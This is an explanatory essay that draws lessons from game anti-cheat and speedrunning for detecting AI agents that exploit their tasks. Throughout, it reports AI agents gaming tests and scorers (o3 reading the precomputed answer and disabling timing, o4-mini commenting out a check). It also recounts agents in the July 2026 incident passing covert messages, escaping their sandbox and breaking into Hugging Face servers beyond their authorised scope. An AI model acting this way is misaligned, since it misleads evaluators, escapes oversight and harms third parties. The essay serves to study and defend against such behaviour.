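# Detecting and preventing AI agent exploits: lessons from game anti-cheat and speedrunning

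## Cheaters, speedrunners and AI agents that exploit their tasks

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. It might steer a boat in a video game, or edit files and run commands on a computer. Its environment is the game, simulator or computer workspace it acts in, together with the task and the scoring. Developers score agents automatically to train and evaluate them, and agents often find a way to get the score without doing the task. An exploit is any way to score or win that the designer did not intend. An agent that uses an exploit to score highly without doing the intended task is reward hacking.

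Video games had a version of this problem long before AI agents did. Operators of online games have fought cheating players for decades. Speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, have spent about as long finding flaws in games and learning to trigger them on demand. Much of what both groups learned plausibly applies to AI agents, though some of it does not.

### Online games and how players cheat in them

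Cheating in early games mostly affected only the cheater. Players of *Castle Wolfenstein* (1981) could buy a "trainer", a program that modified the game to add lives or items. Later, the Game Genie cartridge sat between a game and its console and changed values as the console read them. With online play, games became clients that communicate with a server, and a cheat now gave one player an advantage over others, as the security firm NCC Group explains in its overview of the subject.

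The client is the program on the player's own machine. It reads the mouse and keyboard, draws the picture and sends messages to the server, the operator's machine that connects the players. Operators have a good reason to leave a lot of the work to the client, since a message to the server and back takes time, and a game that waits for it feels sluggish. But the player owns the machine on which the client runs, and can read its memory, replace parts of its code or alter the messages it sends. Alangari and Alharbi (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, covered 88 studies and treat this as the core weakness of online games: the client's surroundings are "fundamentally untrusted". Suppose a client reports that it has just hit another player for 200 damage, and the server accepts the report. A player who can forge that message no longer needs to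 aim. (Server-authoritative design, in which players send only their inputs and the server works out what happens, closes this particular hole.)

Anti-cheat is the general name for the software and procedures that operators use against all this. The main kinds of cheat they face are:

- Seeing hidden information. A wallhack, also known as ESP for "extra-sensory perception", outlines enemies behind walls or shows their health and equipment. It works whenever the client holds information that the screen is not supposed to show.
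- Automated aim. An aimbot moves the crosshair onto an enemy when the player presses the fire button.
- Altered game state. The player moves faster than the rules allow, flies, or walks through walls.
- Bots. A program plays in the person's place, typically to repeat some dull task that earns experience. If the game's messages are simple enough, the bot can generate them itself and do without the official client.

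Some cheats are easier for a game server to detect than others. A character that crosses the map in half a second has broken a rule that the server can check. But a player with a wallhack may send only ordinary messages, so the only clue is that the player keeps guessing correctly where opponents are.

Some exploits need no extra software. In a shooting game, for example, a player can stand on a teammate's head and fire over a wall from a place where nobody expects an enemy. Players disagree about whether this is a legitimate tactic or cheating. NCC Group says the developer largely decides, with some influence from the community.

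### Speedruns, glitches and tool-assisted runs

Most speedrunners, by contrast, welcome new glitches. A glitch is behaviour that a game's makers did not intend and that players can trigger.

How much time a glitch saves depends on the game. *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) has 32 levels, but the fastest runs play only eight of them because the designers built in hidden "warp zones" that skip the rest. The American runner Niftski set the current record of 4 minutes 54.299 seconds on October 31, 2026, and also holds the record without glitches, at 5:02.685, so the glitches save a little over eight seconds. A glitch saved far more time in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998). In 2012 the runner known as Zfg used one that teleports the player from the first dungeon to the last, and cut the record by almost 12 minutes, to 34:59. The most extreme glitches allow arbitrary code execution, where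 a player's inputs write new instructions into the game's memory and the game then runs them. Some runners use this to jump straight to the closing credits, so the game registers a finish even though they have played almost none of it.

A tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, is a run that someone builds with software instead of playing live. The author uses an emulator, a program that imitates the console, to advance the game one frame at a time and choose which buttons to press on each frame. If the result is disappointing, the author reloads a saved state and tries something else. The finished run is a list of inputs, usually a few kilobytes long. The same inputs must always produce the same result, so anyone with the same game and emulator can replay the list and check that it finishes the game.

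Speedrunners keep tool-assisted speedruns (TASes) on separate leaderboards from live runs, but the people who make them and live runners learn from each other. A TAS limited to inputs a human could make finishes *Super Mario Bros.* in 4:54.265, so Niftski knows that two frames remain to be saved. For years, one trick at the flagpole that ends a level appeared only in TASes, and runners thought it was impossible in real time. In 2016, the glitch hunter Chris Milling found a reliable way to do it by hand, which shows that people may eventually learn to perform exploits that at first only a machine could.

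Volunteers oversee speedrunning, with no company or federation in charge. A runner films the attempt and submits the video to a leaderboard, most often on Speedrun.com, which hosted boards for more than 20,000 games by July 2021. Volunteer moderators review the video, check the timing, and accept or reject the run under the rules of its category, such as any% (any route counts) or glitchless. The volunteers also change the rules, not always smoothly. The *Super Mario Bros.* community voted in early 2026 to ban switching between a keyboard and a controller, then reversed the ban in July after complaints.

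Cheating has a different meaning in speedrunning. The most common offence is splicing, in which a runner joins pieces of several recordings and presents them as one continuous run. Skipping nine tenths of the game is fine if the category allows it and the recording is genuine. Someone testing an AI agent cannot accept skips as readily, because the part the agent skipped was usually the reason for the test.

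### How training strengthens an exploit

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by having it attempt a task many times. The record of everything the agent saw and did during an attempt is called a trajectory. A verifier, the program or model that checks the agent's work, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the agent so that actions from the better-scoring attempts become more likely and actions from the others less likely.

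That adjustment depends only on the score. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task 100 times. In 98 attempts it works honestly, fails and scores 0. In the other two it happens upon a way to satisfy the verifier without solving the task, and scores 1. The average score is 0.02. A common form of RL pushes the agent towards or away from each attempt's behaviour according to how far the score is from the average, so each exploit gets a push of 0.98 in its favour and each honest attempt gets a push of 0.02 against it. The next hundred attempts will contain more exploits. Gui (2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic in *Coding or Cheating*: training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent, just as it would reinforce a real solution. Training can't reinforce an exploit that the agent never tries, but an agent tries many things over a long training run.

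The best-known early case is described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which the player is meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for completing the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

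DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps along the way as well as for the final result. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can also change which strategy is best, and in this case going in circles became the best strategy. A known safe form, "potential-based" shaping, roughly rewards the agent for the change in its progress between one position and the next. Under that scheme, a lap of the lagoon yields no net reward because the boat loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

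Coding agents now provide the more pressing examples. Gui describes a typical training task as a snapshot of a real software project, a description of a bug and a set of hidden tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. The tests are an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a case in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail. The model disabled the check by turning it into a comment, and passed.

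*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the testing organisation METR, describes a more elaborate case. OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. The scoring code calculated the correct answer, ran o3's program, compared the two results and measured the time. o3's program traced back through the running code to the answer that the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure the time properly, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. A game operator would recognise both methods, since the program read information it was not supposed to see, as a wallhack does, and tampered with the scorer's timing, as some cheats tamper with the state of a game.

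The *CoastRunners* agent could not have had any notion that what it did was wrong, since it had no general knowledge of what a race is. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the kernel adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR allows that on some tasks the model may instead be treating the test as a game where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. That would make it less like an aimbot user and more like a speedrunner who has mistaken the category. The two are hard to tell apart from the score alone, and for some purposes the difference does not matter. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define cheating on a test by its effect, which is that the result no longer measures what the test was built to measure. NIST's *Background* to the same work adds that agents that can run code have many more ways to cheat.

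AI agents still exploit their tasks, but how often they do so now varies widely between models. Gui gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks in a workspace with the network blocked and the answers removed, and nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported results from the safety firm Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited its task in 0.8% of test scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%.

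### Where the three settings meet and part

All three settings have a fixed checker, many attempts and a reward for getting past it. The lower half of the table lists the differences that are obvious at first glance.

| | Online games | Speedrunning | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks the rules | Server and anti-cheat software | The game's own code, then a moderator | The verifier |
| Number of attempts | Match after match, by many players | Often thousands for one record | Many per task during training |
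| Reward for beating the checker | Wins and rank | A faster time | A higher score, which training reinforces |
| Who controls the machine | The player | The runner | The developer or tester |
| Standing of exploits | Mostly forbidden | Depends on the category | Unwanted |
| What happens to a new exploit | Cheat makers hide it or sell it | Runners publish it | It stays in the trajectory until someone looks |

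Control of the machine looks like a large advantage for AI developers over game operators, but it is easy to give away. In the kernel task, the scorer ran on METR's side, yet o3's program could still reach into it because the two ran together.

Securing an agent's environment starts with deciding who the adversary is and what counts as breaking the rules. The builder then catalogues known flaws by cause, moves the scoring out of the agent's reach, and searches for remaining exploits to repair before release. Some exploits will survive, and catching agents that use them means running a detector over their trajectories. A detector has a recall (the share of cheaters it flags) and a false positive rate (the share of honest players it flags). The builder also needs to know how often cheating happens. Testers sometimes tell an agent to cheat and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts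 in which it gets the score that way, but this doesn't measure how often it cheats unprompted. Finally, someone must judge each flagged run without punishing a player who was merely very good, and choose a response, expecting the adversary to adapt to it.

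## Defining the adversary and the rules

Before building a defence, a security engineer writes a threat model, which describes what the attacker can access, what they know and what they want. Game operators have used roughly the same one for decades, because the player has always owned the client and wanted to win. AI agents vary much more. An agent that trains in a racing simulator can only steer and accelerate. A coding agent usually has a shell, which runs any command the agent types, and often a network connection.

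The builder also has to write down the rules, because a detector is useless until someone has decided which ways of getting a score count as exploits.

### What the adversary controls

Two kinds of player and two kinds of agent show how much the adversary can differ.

| | Game cheater | Speedrunner | RL agent in a simulator | Language-model agent with a shell and a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
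| Access | The whole client: memory, code and messages | The controller | The simulator's list of actions | Any command, plus whatever the machine and network connect to |
| Knowledge of the checker | Knows the rules; learns about the anti-cheat by testing it or from cheat makers | Studies the game and the category rules closely | Only the score that comes back | May read its documentation or source code, or guess |
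| Attempts | Match after match until a ban | As many as patience allows | As many as the developer will pay for | Many per task in training, and a single run can be very long |
| Sharing of finds | Sells cheats or passes them on | Publishes glitches | Only through training, which changes later copies | Through training, and through any storage that other agents can read |
| Motive | Wins, rank, sometimes money | A faster time and the respect of other runners | None beyond what the score has reinforced | A high score, which it may reason about explicitly |
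| Deterrent | A ban | A rejected run and a damaged reputation | None; the developer must change the score or the simulator | Instructions, to a degree; a ban means nothing to it |

The access row needs the most care, because a short list of permitted inputs can still allow a wide range of effects. A speedrunner has only a controller, but in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* that is enough to edit the inventory. The game identifies each item by an internal number, and *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes a technique that exploits this, called the Reverse Bottle Adventure. The player performs very specific actions that make the game add or remove items, depending on the numbers or amounts of other items already in the inventory. Someone who listed only "buttons and a stick" under access would miss this. The *CoastRunners* agent likewise needed only to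 drive the boat to carry out its exploit.

People who cheat at games know the rules and choose to break them. Many buy their cheats, so an operator can study the sellers as well as the players. An AI agent's exploit may instead emerge during training, without a developer choosing it or a seller supplying it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose training task was to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in this testing feature, used it to access the original, and copied the original into its submission. The submission earned a high reward, so training made the behaviour more likely.

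Like o3, the agent showed some awareness of the problem. In its written reasoning, it raised a possible "grading integrity issue" before concluding that it just needed to solve the task. A language-model agent therefore seems to fall somewhere between a boat-steering program and a human cheater, because training selects the behaviour but the agent can often describe what is wrong with it.

The comparison with human cheaters fails most clearly on deterrence. A banned player loses an account, a rank and perhaps some purchases. A policy, the RL term for the learned rule that turns what an agent sees into its next action, has nothing to lose. OpenAI locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model most responsible for the incident described below, which stops that model but does not deter the next one.

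The closest thing to punishing an agent in training is lowering its score, and the size of the reduction matters. Suppose that honest failure scores 0, an undetected exploit scores 1, and a detector catches exploits with probability *p*. If a caught exploit also scores 0, then cheating on a task the agent can't solve has an expected score of 1 − *p*, which is better than honest failure unless the detector catches every exploit. If a caught exploit scores −*c* instead, the expected score is (1 − *p*) − *pc*, and cheating is worse than honest failure once *c* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the detector catches 90% of exploits, a penalty above about 0.11 is enough. If it catches 50%, the penalty must exceed 1. Even then, the exploits that the detector misses still score 1, so training may push the agent towards those.

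Telling a language-model agent not to cheat works better than one might expect. Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that agents complete by typing commands, allows internet access but instructs agents not to look for task-specific solutions or hints. Its team calls this "surprisingly effective". After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it. At the favourable end of the range, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the instructions. Even so, a notice in a game's lobby would probably not reduce the number of aimbots by a similar amount.

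Bans can still work on the people behind an agent because they, unlike the model, have a reputation to protect. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, a model that exploits a loophole loses the points for that attempt, but a company that rigs its submission has the whole submission removed. OpenBlock, for example, stored encrypted solutions inside its agent OB-1. Terminal-Bench removed the agent, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow uploaded its agent with the tests folder, which it called an accident. Terminal-Bench removed that agent too but invited the company to resubmit. The threat model for a public leaderboard should therefore include the submitter as well as the model.

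### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that some of its agents could access much more than its designers had intended. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must build a working attack on flawed software. The agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards on its public products to measure the most its models could do.

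The boundary was reasonable as designed. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer, where it could run code and edit files. It had no direct internet connection and no channel to agents on other tasks. It needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave it access to a shared internal package server, which fetched them from outside.

Agents could both read from and write to that server. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the server gradually became a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, this took no hacking, since the agents already held shared credentials for the server. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the server.

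OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, after heavy agent activity brought it down. It blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the cybersecurity tests on July 7. A day later, the agents had a new message board, with messages encoded in folder names, and a new way out to the internet.

Some agents then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to ExploitGym. Between July 10 and July 13, they used credentials other people had left exposed online, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Over the following days, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Agents running an internal research model did most of this, but some running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public,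 took part.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face wrote that it had never handled an intrusion like this one, because an autonomous agent system had run it from start to finish. The company had collected more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not yet know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on July 20 and announced this a day later. The models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark, and in that first account OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving it.

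The agents had detailed but incorrect knowledge of the checker. OpenAI recounts that some had read ExploitGym's paper and source code online and found that the public version checks both the flag and whether the agent used the intended flaw to get it. Most agents already had the correct flag by cheating. Because they expected to fail the second check, many kept working on Hugging Face's systems days after finding the flag. OpenAI's internal version had no second check, so the extra work could not have improved their scores. A threat model therefore has to cover both what the checker does and what an agent might believe it does.

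Hard tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to quit among the causes, since the agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible.

Some agents did recognise the limits of their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and arguably unauthorised, then pointed to its goal. Another paused before running unauthorised code, until a third posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. (Agents also pick up cheating from one another in less dramatic settings.)

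These conditions were unusual, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and had switched off safeguards that, according to its later test, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But the first known attempt on the package server, on May 8, came from an agent whose task was to fill in a spreadsheet. It needed documents from links it could not open, and the package server was one of the few tools it had. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that agents sometimes earned a reward for it.

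An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board in late May. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI had evidence that its list of the agents' abilities was out of date, but the tests resumed.

A list of the components an agent can send data to is probably a better starting point than a list of its tools. For each component, the list should state what it can reach and who else reads from it, assuming that it has at least one undiscovered flaw. The tool description "can install packages" sounds harmless, but if OpenAI had listed the package server as a component in this way, the entry would have mentioned the internet and every other agent.

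### Speedrun categories as rulebooks

Knowing what an adversary can do doesn't settle what it is allowed to do. Speedrunners settle this with several sets of rules for the same game, called categories. For example, some players use clipping, which means passing through a wall that is supposed to be solid. The any% category allows clipping because it only requires runners to get from a defined starting state to a defined ending state, by any means the wider community rules permit. In the glitchless category, clipping can invalidate a run. A third common category, 100%, requires runners to complete every objective in the game but usually allows glitches. Each category has its own leaderboard, so any% runners who clip don't compete with glitchless runners.

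The categories also combine. Groß and colleagues note that *Ocarina of Time* has separate boards for any%, 100%, glitchless any% and glitchless 100%. Even any% has limits, because Speedrun.com bans hardware manipulation on every board it hosts. A runner may use the controller to make the game rewrite its own memory, but may not open the console and change the memory with a wire.

Speedrunning communities often decide by poll what counts as a glitch, and the resulting rules may list the permitted techniques, the banned ones, or both. Scholars have looked for a more principled definition. The game researcher James Newman distinguishes between making the best use of intended mechanics, exploiting programming errors, and deliberately manipulating the game's inner workings. Walking backwards in *Ocarina of Time*, which is faster than walking forwards, is an example of the first. Clipping exploits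 a programming error, and the Reverse Bottle Adventure manipulates the game's inner workings. Groß and colleagues count the second and third categories as glitches but acknowledge that the community has no universal definition.

Another researcher, Ricksand, objects that voting makes the rules arbitrary. Ricksand would allow a mechanic in a glitchless run only if using it does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Walking through a stone wall would be ruled out if walls in that world are solid. Groß and colleagues reply that some technical glitches leave no trace in the fictional world, and that what is true in a fiction is partly up to its audience. They add that speedrunning is inherently arbitrary anyway. This seems right for speedrunning, where the rules mainly need to be the same for everyone on a leaderboard. But the result of an AI agent test is also supposed to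 predict how the agent will perform elsewhere, and a vote cannot settle whether it does.

Outside speedrunning, players tend to judge an exploit by whether it hurts other players. For *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, Backus (2025) interviewed six players, who objected to exploits mainly when they spoiled the game for someone else. The sample is small and Backus already knew some of the participants, but the finding agrees with earlier research on how players define cheating. Backus also notes a stricter minority view that any help from outside the game is cheating, including a walkthrough or a tip from a friend.

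Developers have their own interests when they decide whether something is a bug or a feature. Backus retells a case of two bugs in games from the same developer. One let players get around paid purchases and gain an advantage over others, and the developer declared it a bug and removed it. The other let players collect materials with slightly less time and effort. It did not directly replace anything on sale, and the developer declared it a feature. If the rule is "whatever the designer intended", the designer may decide what was intended after seeing how the bug affects revenue.

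### Cheating as a breach of the evaluator's intent

NIST, the US standards agency, nevertheless defines cheating on AI evaluations by the evaluator's intent. Under its definition, a model cheats if its solution violates that intent, even if the model breaks no explicit rule in its prompt. NIST does not try to determine whether the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution violated the task's implicit expectations.

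NIST's reasons concern measurement. A result that rests on an unintended solution may not hold outside the test. It can also make comparisons unfair, because a model that solves the task as intended scores lower than one that uses a loophole. Neither problem depends on what the model understood, so by this definition o3's manipulation of the kernel timer is cheating, and so is a model's use of a loophole it didn't notice.

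This spares the evaluator from having to infer the model's intent, but it requires someone to know and state the evaluator's own. Newman concedes that a game designer's intent is difficult to establish. An evaluator who writes a test can at least say what it is for, but many evaluators run tests that other people wrote. Evaluators may also be tempted, after a model finds a correct but surprising solution, to decide that they had meant to forbid it. Writing the intent down before the first run removes most of that temptation.

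NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions as an important but separate issue, and sets it aside. Developers can't, because a company deciding whether to release a model would want to know whether a bad result came from a vague task or from an agent that understood the user's intent and ignored it anyway. This distinction is even harder to draw in training, where finding a shortcut is often what an engineer wants, a point OpenAI makes about its own training tasks.

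The choice of rule can change an ExploitGym score considerably. *Learning to Cheat* (Doyhenard, 2026) reports that the strongest model in ExploitGym's published results captured 226 flags, but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. In speedrunning terms, these are an any% score and a glitchless score. Both are useful, because the first measures how often the model can break into something and the second how often it can exploit the intended flaw. Confusion arises when someone reports one score as the other, or when an agent works towards one while the scorer counts the other, as happened at OpenAI.

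### One agent run under three rulebooks

In May 2026 Poolside, a company that trains coding models, published a case that is useful for comparison. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Codex was working on a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Appen, a data company, worked with Poolside on detecting reward hacking. Its *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* reports that the agent searched the web for the commands from a specific speedrun that corresponded to its task. Suppose the agent entered those commands and they worked.

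Any% rules allow the run. Runners often learn published routes from one another. Groß and colleagues describe a programmer, Iškovs, who used software to plan a route through *Morrowind*. The only runner on that category's leaderboard at the time had learned the route from Iškovs's work. Even a glitchless leaderboard would normally accept a copied route if it contained no banned glitch.

Speedrunning is relaxed about where routes come from because so much of the skill lies in carrying them out, and a player who copies a route may still need thousands of attempts to complete it. An agent that copies a list of typed commands has almost nothing left to do. It is more like someone who downloads another author's tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) and submits the file under their own name.

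The run scores 0 under the leaderboard rules for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the submission's other attempts keep their scores. Terminal-Bench considers a model to be reward hacking when it completes a task without demonstrating the capability the task is meant to measure, for example by finding a solution on the internet. A model reviews the record of every passing attempt, and the submitter can challenge its findings. Terminal-Bench applied the same penalty to ForgeCode, whose agent had in several cases downloaded a solution and copied it into its own instruction file. If the company itself had put the commands there, Terminal-Bench would have removed the whole submission.

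Under NIST's definition, whether the run is cheating depends on what the evaluator was trying to find out. If the task was meant to test whether an agent can work out the moves for itself, the run is cheating, regardless of whether Codex thought searching was allowed. If it was meant to test whether an agent with a browser can get the job done, searching was a sensible approach. Terminal-Bench's stated purpose suggests the first reading, so the pass should not count under either NIST's definition or the leaderboard's rules. Neither supports a conclusion about OpenAI's motives, and Appen points out that the run alone is not evidence that OpenAI trained the model specifically to exploit Terminal-Bench.

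Look-ups like this need rules because enough of them can account for much of a score. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of the coding company Cursor used an agent to audit runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software bugs that have since been fixed. Jain found that 63% of the successful runs by the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. The model's scores dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the project's version history and restricted internet access. Poolside found the same two leaks across the official versions of all four agent benchmarks in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

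Evaluators have responded with different rules. Epoch AI's setup for *SWE-bench Verified*, a related benchmark of bug fixes, gives the agent no network access and removes all version history later than the original bug report. This blocks access to online solutions, but it also stops the agent from consulting online documentation, as programmers ordinarily do. Terminal-Bench 3.0 keeps the network and relies partly on the instruction it gives the agent. *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of 1980s text adventures, comes closest to a speedrun category. In its With Clues mode, the agent receives the games' official hint booklets, which contain cryptic hints instead of a full walkthrough. Because the mode specifies what help the agent gets, there is no need to argue afterwards about whether that help was fair.

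Written as a speedrun category, the rules for the Codex task might look like this:

- **Start and finish.** The agent begins with a clean copy of the machine and must reach the winning state within the time limit.
- **Sources.** It may read manuals and general documentation. It may not use walkthroughs, speedruns or other solutions to this task. (A separate category could allow them, with its own leaderboard.)
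- **Off limits in every category.** The agent may not touch the scorer, the machine that hosts it, other agents' runs or any system outside the task. This rule corresponds to the ban on hardware manipulation.
- **Proof.** The submitter supplies the full trajectory, as a runner supplies a video.
- **Penalties.** A banned source costs the agent that attempt. Contact with anything off limits stops the whole test until a person has looked at it.
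- **Giving up.** The agent may report that it can't finish, and in training that report scores higher than a detected exploit.

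## Cataloguing glitches and task flaws by cause

Once the rules are settled, the builder can start listing the known ways of breaking them. Sorting the list by what went wrong in the software helps because flaws with the same cause often need the same repair, and someone who has found one can look for others. Speedrunners have kept lists of glitches for decades, and a group of software engineers has sorted part of one such list by cause.

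### 237 glitches in four Mario games

*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) studies glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988), *Super Mario World* (1990) and *Super Mario 64* (1996). Much the same team made the first three, which are 2D side-scrollers. A larger team made *Super Mario 64*, which is 3D. The paper takes its glitches from fan-written pages such as Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario Bros. glitches*.

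For each glitch, the researchers looked for the programming weakness that made it possible in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list that gives engineers standard names for kinds of mistakes. They then grouped the weaknesses under the broader headings of an older scheme, the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms. One author coded the three older games and another coded *Super Mario 64*. A third merged the results, and the group discussed them until they all agreed. The researchers performed all but three of the glitches in the older games themselves. They lacked the skill to do this in *Super Mario 64*, so they relied on other people's videos.

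| Kind of error | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 | 1996 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
| Mishandled exceptional cases | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Input validation | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
| Code quality | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) | 21 (9%) |
| Environment (mostly level design) | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |
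| Misuse of another function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0%) |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Errors of time and state occur when events happen in the wrong order, or when the game keeps data it should have cleared. Incomplete cleanup was the most common single weakness, with 32 glitches. In the 1985 game, for example, if a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in level 5-2, he restarts the level climbing a vine that isn't there. Input validation errors include numbers too large for the space the game gives them. For example, a player who loses a life while holding 128 lives gets an immediate "game over".

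The researchers could not match 58 of the glitches, about a quarter, to anything in the CWE. They added seven weaknesses to cover them:

- **Bad boundary definition** (20 glitches). The edges of a level or object are in the wrong place. In *Super Mario 64*, a precise jump off a boundary wall gets Mario onto the castle roof without the 120 stars he normally needs.
- **Correct but surprising behaviour** (14). The program does what its makers wrote, and the result is still odd. Destroying the boss's fire, for instance, yields an unlimited supply of coins.
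- **Entity limit** (9). The game tries to load more objects than it has room for, so some vanish or turn invisible.
- **Incorrectly shared behaviour** (5). Two different objects act alike. One of the flying bullets in the 1985 game sometimes behaves like a lift.
- **State exit too early** (5). An object leaves a change of state that should have run to its end.
- **Improper correction of an illegal state** (3). The game tries to repair a fault and creates another.
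- **Failure to recheck a condition** (2). A vine in *Super Mario Bros. 3* stops growing if it scrolls off the screen halfway.

Between 1985 and 1996, input errors fell from 50% of the glitches to 5%, while errors of time and state rose from 28% to 54%. Forward and colleagues suggest that experience and better programming tools removed the simple mistakes, while larger games had more state that could go wrong. The 1985 game has about 8,000 lines of code, and a fan reconstruction of *Super Mario 64* has more than 600,000.

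This is plausible, but a different person classified the glitches in the 1996 game, *Super Mario 64*. All 17 of the glitches in which a game checks something early and uses the result late are in that game, which may partly reflect how that person classified them. But input errors also fell from 50% to 14% across the three games that one person classified, so the trend doesn't depend on *Super Mario 64* alone. The overall figure for time and state depends on it more, dropping from 45% to 37% when that game is excluded.

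The researchers also worked without the games' source code, so they inferred each cause from what they saw on the screen. That probably explains why they found only one misuse of another function, since such mistakes are hard to recognise without the code. They assigned almost every glitch a single cause, though many plausibly have two.

### Four glitches step by step

**The wall jump.** On every frame, *Super Mario Bros.* moves Mario according to his speed without first checking for obstacles. If he ends up inside a wall, the game pushes him out afterwards. When the player presses jump, the game separately checks for a solid block directly below him. If Mario sinks one pixel into a brick wall with his foot level with the top of a brick, the check finds that brick and allows a jump in mid-air before the game has finished pushing him out. Each piece of code works as intended, but they run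 in the wrong order. TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted speedruns (TASes), lists the conditions for the jump as some speed towards the wall, feet at the boundary between two bricks (there is one every 16 pixels), and at least one pixel of overlap.

**The race won in zero seconds.** In *Super Mario 64*, a character called Koopa the Quick challenges Mario to race him to a flag on a mountaintop. The Mushroom Kingdom's *Super Mario 64 (N64)* explains how to win before the race starts:

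1. The player puts on the wing cap, which lets Mario fly, and takes off very close to Koopa. This triggers the challenge, but the game waits for Mario to land before showing it.
2. The player steers Mario into a cannon, fires him to a second cannon on a floating island, and fires him from there to the mountaintop.
3. Mario lands beside the flag. The game now shows the challenge, and the player accepts.
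4. The timer starts and immediately stops at 0'00"00, because Mario is already at the flag.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The program checks a condition (Mario is near Koopa) and acts on it later, when it no longer holds. The player doesn't get the star for winning the race, however, because the game deactivates Koopa when Mario reaches the flag and never brings him back, according to Ukikipedia's *Footrace with Koopa the Quick*. The player therefore has a perfect score without having completed the task, a result that people who train agents often see. Players also keep records without the glitch because it "trivializes the category", according to Ukikipedia's *In-Game Timer records*, which lists 1.73 seconds as the best tool-assisted time without it.

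**The wall moonwalk.** When Mario is partly inside a wall in *Super Mario Bros.*, the game pushes him in the opposite direction to his steering, as TASVideos explains. This usually gets him out, because he was steering towards the wall when he ran into it. But if he turns round just before he enters the wall, the game correctly detects that he is inside it, then pushes him further in and through to the other side.

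**Parallel universes.** *Super Mario 64* stores Mario's position as floating-point numbers, which can be enormous. To find the floor beneath him, however, it first converts the position to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Anything larger or smaller wraps around by a multiple of 65,536. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* gives the example of a coordinate of 40,000, which becomes

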